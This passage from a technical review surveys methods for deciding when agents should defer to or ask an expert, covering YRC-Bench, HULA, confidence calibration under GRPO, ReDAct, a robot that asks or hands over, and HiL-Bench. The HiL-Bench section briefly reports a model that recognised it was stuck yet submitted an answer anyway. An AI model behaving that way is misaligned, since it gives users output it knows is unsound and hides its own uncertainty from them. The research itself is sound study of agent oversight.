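| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 32.1 s |
| 300 | 10 | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 44.6 s |
| 300 | 3 | 3.0% | 34.8 s |
| 300 | 30 | 1.9% | 34.6 s |

An ensemble without priors drove reasonably well and crossed fastest, so ordinary driving tests could easily lead a developer to choose a prior that leaves the ensemble unable to detect fast cars. If the prior's scale is too large, the trainable networks have difficulty compensating for it. The right scale also depends on the size of the rewards, so a developer can't simply copy the value of 300 to another task. More networks improve the uncertainty estimate but require more computation. Training took 12 hours for the DQN, 72 for the ensemble of ten and 96 for EQN.

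The speed test involved no randomness, so it doesn't show whether disagreement stays low for a hidden car. The familiar traffic included hidden cars and drivers with unpredictable intentions, and the epistemic trigger added little to the crossing time there. This suggests that it rarely stopped the truck without good reason. But the aleatoric trigger was also active, and the two may often have fired together. If so, the epistemic trigger would add no time even if it responded to noise.

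### YRC-Bench

The backup program at the intersection could only stop, and using it carried no penalty. Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a benchmark with more capable experts and a penalty for using their help. An agent first trains alone on one set of tasks, then faces harder or unfamiliar tasks together with an expert it has never worked with. At every step, a hand-over rule decides which of them acts, so the agent can also take control back. The rule can use the agent's internal features but not the expert's.

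The 19 environments come from three collections. Three are MiniGrid puzzles, most of which have larger grids at test time. Eleven are Procgen games, where the agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones. The other five are CLIPort tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects of new shapes and colours. The MiniGrid and Procgen agents learned with PPO, but the CLIPort agents learned from 100 demonstrations, so those five environments don't test reinforcement learning agents. The experts are PPO agents trained on the test tasks, except in CLIPort, where the expert is a hand-written program.

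The score subtracts a charge from the reward for every step the expert takes:

$$r_t - \alpha \bar R, \qquad \bar R = \frac{\text{expert's average return}}{\text{expert's average episode length}} .$$

Suppose the expert earns 10 in 50 steps, so $\bar R = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each step of help lowers the score by 0.1, so an agent that earns 10 with 20 steps of help scores 8. An agent that always asks scores 5, and one that never asks scores the 4 it earns alone. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.8, always asking scores 2, which is worse than never asking. The benchmark tests six values of $\alpha$ up to 1 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

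### Rehearsing with a weaker agent

Before the test, the developer doesn't have access to the expert or the test tasks, so cannot directly choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues rehearse the test on the training tasks, with the fully trained agent as the expert and an undertrained version as the agent. For the robot arm, for example, the undertrained version had seen 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The developer picks the threshold that scores best in the rehearsal and uses it in the real test.

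Rehearsing with a weaker agent is realistic only if that agent does about as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will do on the test tasks, so the developer has to know roughly how badly the real agent will do. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weaker agent, so their results don't cover cases where the rehearsal is unrealistic.

Moving a threshold from one agent to another made little difference in most of these environments, even though the amount of training an agent receives affects the scale of its scores (see the section on calibration). When Danesh and colleagues instead chose the threshold under the true test conditions, results improved noticeably in only a few environments, mainly the games *bossfight* and *coinrun*.

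### No consistent winner

The first version of the study, from February 2025, compares 23 methods and more than 2,600 hand-over rules. A journal version, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *YRC-Bench*, later revised some of the counts. In the first version, the methods are:

- three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at each step
- random requests with a probability chosen in the rehearsal
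- the five scores from a single policy described earlier: maximum probability, margin, entropy, maximum logit and energy
- Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, with seven combinations of inputs
- an oracle with the same seven combinations, which learns its rule on the test tasks.

Apart from the oracle, no method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in the rehearsal were best in 14, and fixed rules that ignored the agent's situation were best in the other five. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, also did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments.

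Counting wins makes good methods look worse than they are, because similar methods split the wins. Maximum probability, margin and entropy often rank states in nearly the same order, so all three could do well in every environment without any of them winning often. By chance alone, the most frequent winner among 16 equally good methods would typically take three or four of the 19 environments. The count therefore shows that no method dominates, but the choice of method may still matter.

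Random requests have two advantages in this benchmark. The tuned probability can be 0 or 1, so the method includes never asking and always asking as special cases. And if the test tasks are hard throughout, few requests are wasted. Suppose the expert adds 0.15 to the return at each of 50 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Any 20 requests then bring a net gain of 1. A trigger score beats random requests only if help is worth much more at some steps than at others and the score identifies those steps.

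### Policy scores against a novelty detector

Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, so that distance from that point measures novelty. The five policy scores together significantly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, with the largest differences in the games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues conclude that simple scores often suffice when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour and not the appearance of the environment.

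Some of the difference may come from how the detector was set up. It used a software library's default settings, without tuning. The candidate thresholds for the policy scores were at every tenth percentile, but those for Deep SVDD were evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores. If nearly all scores lie between 0 and 1 but one is 100, eleven evenly spaced candidates would be about 0, 10, 20 and so on, and none would separate the ordinary cases from each other.

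The paper also gives two contradictory rules for the detector. The main text treats large distances as a sign of unfamiliar states, which is correct for Deep SVDD, but the appendix has the agent hand over control when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix, the agent asked for help in the most familiar states. Even if they used the correct rule, they tested only one detector, and the 23 methods did not include the stronger detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, such as PEDM.

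### What the oracle adds

The oracle uses PPO to learn when to hand over, practising with the real expert on the test tasks. No developer in the benchmark's setting could do this, so Danesh and colleagues use the oracle to estimate how much better a hand-over rule could be.

The practical methods came close to the oracle in three environments. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a threshold on the maximum logit matched the oracle. In LavaGap, where a wrong step into lava is fatal, the margin and one version of Deep SVDD came closest. In the climbing game *climber*, the policy scores were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle.

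The robot arm tasks were much harder. When the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the worst version of the oracle scored 0.83, while the best practical method scored 0.73. In the other four robot tasks, the oracle led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of each method at a time. As with the thresholds, better selection among the existing rules rarely helped. But replacing the rules with the oracle's improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They infer that comparing one number with a threshold is too simple a rule.

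The experiment does not fully support that inference. The oracle's rules are more flexible than a threshold, but the oracle also learned them by practicing with the real expert on the test tasks, so either difference could explain the improvement. Training an equally flexible network in the rehearsal, without the test tasks, would separate the two effects. The benchmark supports such training, and Danesh and colleagues suggest it as future work.

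Versions of the oracle that received the raw observation, such as the image of the game, did better in 15 of the 19 environments than versions that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in MiniGrid, where observations are simple and the internal features already contain most of the relevant information. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

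This fits the earlier concern about the truck's encoder, since a rule with access to the raw speed could tell fast cars from slow ones even if the encoder gave them the same features. But the oracle can also learn directly that this agent tends to fail near a certain kind of obstacle, without measuring uncertainty, which is closer to estimating the gain from asking. A trigger without experience of the test tasks might not benefit from raw observations in the same way.

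Danesh and colleagues credit *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and others, 2024) with early work on yielding control. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It is a difficult case for policy scores because an agent can be confident about how to reach the wrong goal. YRC-Bench extended the 2024 work with a formal definition of the problem, the rehearsal and many more environments.

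### Asking when the return is uncertain

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, ask for help when the variance of the return is high. Their agent, HULA, learns the usual Q-value and a second quantity, $M$, which is the average of the squared return. Squaring a reward plus the discounted later return gives the training target for $M$:

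$$r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a') .$$

The variance is then $M - Q^2$. (The paper prints the middle term without the factor $r$, presumably by mistake.)

In state A, where the return is 1 or 9 with equal probability, $M$ is $(1+81)/2 = 41$ and $Q$ is 5, so the variance is 16. If the state one step earlier always leads to A without a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.95, then that state's $M$ is 37.0 and its $Q$ is 4.75, so its variance is 14.4. The agent can therefore ask for help before it reaches A.

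This is aleatoric uncertainty. It is a useful reason to ask in these experiments, though it seems like the wrong one, since the expert can remove the randomness. On two of the grid maps, the floor is slippery, so the agent's chosen move succeeds only 45% of the time. Otherwise, the agent moves in a random direction, which never happens to the expert. On the third map, the agent sees only the five-by-five area around it and can't distinguish some places from others, while the expert knows the agent's exact position. Both cases resemble the example of the hidden car and the expert with a roadside camera.

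Singi and colleagues first checked the variance estimates against the results of many simulated runs. They then compared HULA with an agent that learned to call the expert as an ordinary action, with a penalty for each call. Training each agent of this kind on the slippery maps took about 70,000 calls to the expert, while training HULA took none.

| Map | Highest-variance states identified | Return for the same number of calls |
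|---|---|---|
| Slippery, with traps | 4 of 5 | About equal |
| Slippery, with a risky shortcut | 1 of 5 | Trained caller better |
| Limited view | 4 of 5 | HULA better with three to eight calls |

On the shortcut map, the trained caller learned to walk into the dangerous alley because the expert would take over there. HULA learned its route as if it would always act alone, so it went around the alley and had less use for the expert. The theoretical rule for asking avoids HULA's problem because both of its values include the effects of later requests, while HULA's variance includes only the risk of acting alone.

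The number of requests was easier to adjust with HULA, however, because a developer can change its threshold after training, whereas the trained caller needs a new training run for each penalty. On the shortcut map, no penalty that Singi and colleagues tried produced an agent that completed the task with exactly two calls.

These maps were the same in training and testing, so the experiments did not test unfamiliar situations, where HULA's variance estimate could be as unreliable as the spread of a distributional agent.

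### Advice during training

Singi and colleagues consider RCMP the closest earlier method. Da Silva and others introduced it in 2020 in a paper on uncertainty-aware action advising. With RCMP, the agent asks the expert for advice when the variance between several value functions is high. Like Nuttall's student DQN, it needs the expert during training.

On a slippery map, RCMP and HULA should request help at almost opposite times. RCMP's variance should be high at first and fall as the agent learns the average return in each state, so its requests should become rarer. HULA's estimate near a trap should settle at a high value. Fewer requests over time are an advantage if the expert's role is to teach, but a disadvantage if the expert has an ability that the agent can never learn, such as moving without slipping.

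Other methods ask for help based on what could go wrong instead of on a general measure of uncertainty. According to Singi and colleagues, PAINT trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and asks the expert for help when the agent can't avoid entering one. Such a classifier could give a low score to a random outcome that does no lasting harm, but it may be wrong about an unfamiliar state.

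### A language model as the expert

A PPO agent used dropout to decide when to consult a language model while crossing FrozenLake, a grid with holes. Consulting the model did not improve the agent's performance on the kind of grid it had trained on. In transfer tasks, the agent and model together reached a reward of 0.95.

The agent asked for help at every step on the smaller grids, so its trigger made the same requests there as a rule that always asks. The result shows that the language model could help on grids where the agent could not manage alone, and that the score was high there, but it doesn't show that the agent could pick out the difficult decisions within a task.

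### Why the results differ

The trials disagree about how useful uncertainty scores are partly because they gave the experts different advantages:

| Trial | Trigger score | Expert's advantage | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Disagreement between ten networks | None, it only stops | Faster cars |
| YRC-Bench | One policy's outputs, or a novelty detector | Training or rules for the test tasks | Harder levels, larger grids or new objects |
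| HULA | Variance of the return | No slipping, or knowledge of its position | None |
| FrozenLake | Policy entropy with dropout | A language model's general knowledge | Grid size |

At the intersection, a single decision often determines the outcome, and stopping is nearly always safe. A score can therefore prevent many collisions even if it often raises false alarms. A robot arm stacking blocks has to make a long series of good decisions. If the expert corrects one movement and hands control back to an agent that can't handle the next, asking for help may achieve little. This may partly explain the large gap between practical methods and the oracle in the robot tasks.

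Hoel et al. and Singi et al. tried a range of thresholds and reported the results for each. This shows what a score can achieve, but a developer would have to choose a threshold before knowing those results. Danesh et al. chose theirs in advance, which is harder and more realistic.

Results also depend on how each trial penalises requests for help. The truck loses only time when it asks, so it can ask often and still have an excellent collision rate. In YRC-Bench, needless requests directly reduce the score. A trigger that looks good at the intersection could therefore look mediocre in YRC-Bench without being any worse at recognising unfamiliar states.

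### Comparisons that are missing

None of these trials compares all five families. YRC-Bench takes its scores from single policies and includes no value-based agents, distributional agents or ensembles. It therefore can't show whether, for example, disagreement between several PPO critics would beat random requests with the same experts.

Hoel and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they trained distributional and ensemble agents in the same traffic. But they reported results with the faster cars only for the two agents with ensembles, so it is unknown whether the spread of IQN's predicted returns would also have stopped the truck or would have stayed low as the truck pulled out. Both ensemble agents explored by approximate posterior sampling, but the trigger was the variance between their networks, so the trial does not test posterior sampling separately from ensembles.

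Other experiments compare more scores but leave out part of the deferral problem. In Nuttall's experiment, the teacher gave advice only during training. The task-rejection test compared UVU with ensembles of different sizes but had no expert to take over the rejected tasks. Charpentier and colleagues tested four estimators on the same base agent, but the agent never handed over control.

Even when a trial includes several methods, the agents may differ in driving skill as well as in the scores that trigger a request. With no threshold, EQN collided in 0.9% of episodes in familiar traffic and the ensemble with random priors in 1.5%. A difference in collisions after thresholds are added could therefore come from better driving instead of better requests. To isolate the score, researchers could fix the driving policy, train the other networks only to estimate uncertainty, and give every method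 the same expert and the same number of requests. The test traffic would need to contain both fast cars and hidden ones.

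## Robots and language-model agents

Developers rarely train the largest agents by reinforcement learning from scratch. They first train a model to imitate a huge collection of text, or recordings of people controlling a robot. If they use reinforcement learning at all, they add it late and usually use policy gradients, which train the agent to act well rather than to report accurately what it doesn't know.

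Some of the methods that worked best on small tasks take too much compute to use with large language models. A developer can train 35 value networks for a grid world, but not 35 copies of a large language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a deployed language model is a single set of weights, so there are no other models to compare its predictions with. The usual formula then gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero and attributes all of the model's uncertainty to chance. Substitutes that need less compute include ensembles whose members share one large model and differ only in a small set of added weights.

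Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for language models. The truck's developers know that no car in training had a target speed above 15 m/s, but nobody can list everything missing from a training set that covers much of the internet. Many studies of language models therefore test whether an uncertainty score picks out wrong answers, whatever caused them. In these tests, the AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one.

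### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers can calculate a confidence score from these probabilities or have the model output one with its answer.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both before and after training with GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer counts as 0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. A lucky guess gets as much credit as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets no more than a mistake. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026)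 notes that such rewards encourage models to guess when uncertain.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on maths problems. On one set of competition problems, its average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five maths tests. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and RLCR is a method that also rewards accurate confidence.

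| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| After RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 |

GRPO reduced the calibration error, but only because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. The AUROC fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, and stated confidence ended up barely better than guessing. Ma and colleagues emphasise another measure, which counts only overconfidence and rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. This measure is hard to interpret because their formula makes overconfidence one part of the calibration error, yet after GRPO it is larger than the total calibration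 error.

They also argue that rewarding only correctness must drive all the probability onto a single answer. It can do so but doesn't have to, because if two differently worded answers are both right, any split of the probability between them earns the same reward.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $q$ with each answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

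$$y - (q-y)^2 .$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.4. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

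Without the first $y$, the model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would average −0.21. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that rewarding calibration alone may reduce accuracy. It also describes rewards that deliberately favour overconfidence or underconfidence. A developer who is more worried about missed requests for help than needless ones could choose a reward that favours underconfidence.

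RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.532 for GRPO, but on the competition problems from 2024 its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with GRPO's 40.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, training it to be right more often also raises its confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

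The paper's own method, DCPO, rewards solution tokens only for correctness and confidence tokens only for calibration. Its average accuracy was 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.128. On the 2024 problems, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR.

DCPO's reward still slightly favours overconfidence. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that combines the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in the group. If the two have equal weight and 70% of the answers are right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets the smallest average penalty by always stating 0.85, the more common target.

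Maths problems have no random outcomes, so none of these tests show whether stated confidence separates ignorance from chance.

### Handing single steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* uses token probabilities to decide when a small language model should hand a step to a larger one. Its best trigger score, which it calls perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of an action's $L$ tokens:

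$$u = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i .$$

An action with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. The agent writes out its reasoning before each action, so the researchers tested whether the action or the reasoning gives the better signal. Another language model labeled 2,411 steps as sensible or mistaken. Three such scores had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the reasoning.

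The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers used 100 practice episodes to choose a threshold at which the larger model would take about five steps per episode. The table gives results for 400 new episodes.

| Who decides | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, random steps to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
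| Small model, uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Deferring about 15% of steps to the larger model matched its performance at roughly a third of the cost. But random deferral achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from using the larger model at all. The remaining 3.8 points are only slightly larger than the sampling error, although deferring based on perplexity also beat random deferral with the other pairs of models.

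Requests for help in ALFWorld came mostly late in an episode, because the small model became more uncertain as a failing attempt went on. By then, the larger model may have had mistakes to undo. Like action entropy, perplexity can be high just because two actions are equally good.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compared five triggers, including ReDAct's, with a learned value function that combines many uncertainty signals. Each method had to decide when to give an agent extra guidance, not when to replace it. The value function scored highest in 11 of 12 settings. Guiding every attempt helped one model on the AppWorld benchmark but lowered another's score by 9.9 points. These results support the theoretical rule that a request for help should depend on the expected gain, with uncertainty as one input to that estimate.

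An agent's confidence can be accurate for each step but wrong for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of two steps that each succeed half of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

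### Missing instructions and missing competence

The same study sorts an agent's uncertainty by its source and gives suitable responses to each:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A request has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model lacks a fact or has an outdated one | Look it up or defer |
| Tools and environment | Search results contradict each other | Check or repeat the query |
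| Accumulated error | An early misreading affects later steps | Go back or replan |
| Other agents | Several agents make the same mistake and agree | Weigh claims and keep dissenting views |

The study classifies the uncertainty in an unclear request as aleatoric, although one question to the user can resolve it. The label makes sense for the model, since more training wouldn't reveal what this particular user wants. The case resembles that of the hidden car, which an expert with a roadside camera can see.

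A robot that lacks a skill needs different help from one that doesn't know what the user wants. If a robot can't fit a block into a hole, it will still fail after the user explains exactly which hole to use, so someone else has to take control. A single uncertainty score can be equally high in both cases, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to ask a question or hand over the task.

### A robot that acts, asks or hands over

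Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a robot system that makes this distinction. Its movements come from a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. At each stage of a task, the system works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A learned model of the environment predicts what the cameras would show after each one.
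3. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes each predicted outcome in words.
4. A vision-language model then estimates how likely each distinct outcome is to be what the user wants. It also gives a probability to "none of the above".
5. Conformal prediction supplies a cut-off, and the system keeps every option above it.

If only one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" is left, a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the corrections.

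Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in step 4, so the researchers have the model list what the user might mean before it rates the options. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the user being right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1. Both scores are above a cut-off of 0.08, so both options stay and the robot asks for help.

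The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm that placed a cup in one of two bins. They ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| System | Success, clear | Success, ambiguous | Wrong action, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Model picks a movement, no calibration | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
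| Calibrated, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Under ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions reduced the number of trials with wrong actions from eight to two. Learning from corrections raised the success rate but increased the number of trials with wrong actions to four, because the robot acted in every trial. These differences are uncertain, with only 20 trials per cell.

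The system also needed less human control than a method that requests help when several copies of the policy disagree. People controlled the arm on 6% of steps in the cup task and 5% in a harder block-insertion task, compared with 16% and 26% for the disagreement method. Policies can disagree about how to move even when every proposed movement would succeed, just as separately trained PPO agents can disagree about a tie. However, the researchers counted each question as only one step of human control, which favours a system that asks questions.

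The robot asks for the right kind of help only if the predicted outcomes are accurate. If the environment model wrongly predicts that a movement will succeed with an unfamiliar object, the robot may carry it out without asking for help. The experiments don't cover this case well because the test instructions came from the same set as the calibration instructions.

Detecting failure is also difficult for vision-language-action policies, which turn images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to Yuan and colleagues, a spread in the proposed actions can reveal distribution shift or noisy execution, but it doesn't always predict failure, since a task such as grasping a cup can be done well in many ways. Their system needs only a varied set of proposals, so it should work with these policies too, but they did not test it on one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*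 describes a promising signal from robot navigation, where the pattern of uncertainty over several steps warned of failures such as moving back and forth, stalling or taking ever longer detours.

### Coding agents with gaps in their instructions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether coding agents notice missing instructions. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, and created three to five gaps in each, where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a task might require counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. When one agent could read the SQL tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

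The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies missing information if the question asks about it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Agents solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had full information from the start, but only 4–24% when they had to judge whether to ask.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, may ask | SQL gaps found | Software, full information | Software, may ask | Software gaps found |
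|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop looks so severe partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it independently finds each of four gaps with 61% probability, it finds all four in 14% of attempts and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That chance is close to the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SQL. It would rise to 89% if the probability per gap were 85%, so a moderate improvement in asking can greatly increase the number of solved tasks.

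An agent that notices a problem doesn't always ask for help. Trinh and colleagues report that in one class of SQL failures, Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This happened in nine of 20 failures (45%) when it had no way to ask, and in eight of 20 when it could ask.

### Training an agent to ask

The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on 120 tasks from each domain separately. The agent gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, finding one adds 0.55, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap. The reward did not depend on whether the agent solved the task.

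Ask-F1 combines the share of gaps an agent finds with the share of its questions that address one. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, because just 8% of its questions were relevant. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in a blog post on *HiL-Bench*, report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software engineering tasks. The model also solved more tasks. Training on either kind of task alone improved its questions on the other.

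Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. A simpler explanation is that it learned a general habit of asking specific questions, since every training and test task had at least three gaps in its instructions. Tasks with complete instructions would show whether the trained model refrains from asking when it has no need to. The benchmark also tests only missing instructions. The simulated colleague can supply a fact but can't take over a task that is too hard for the agent.

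Some newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page ranked Muse Wonder first with 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower at 35.3, and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. These scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of tasks overall. The ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement about asking and how much from training on similar tasks, 200 of which are public.
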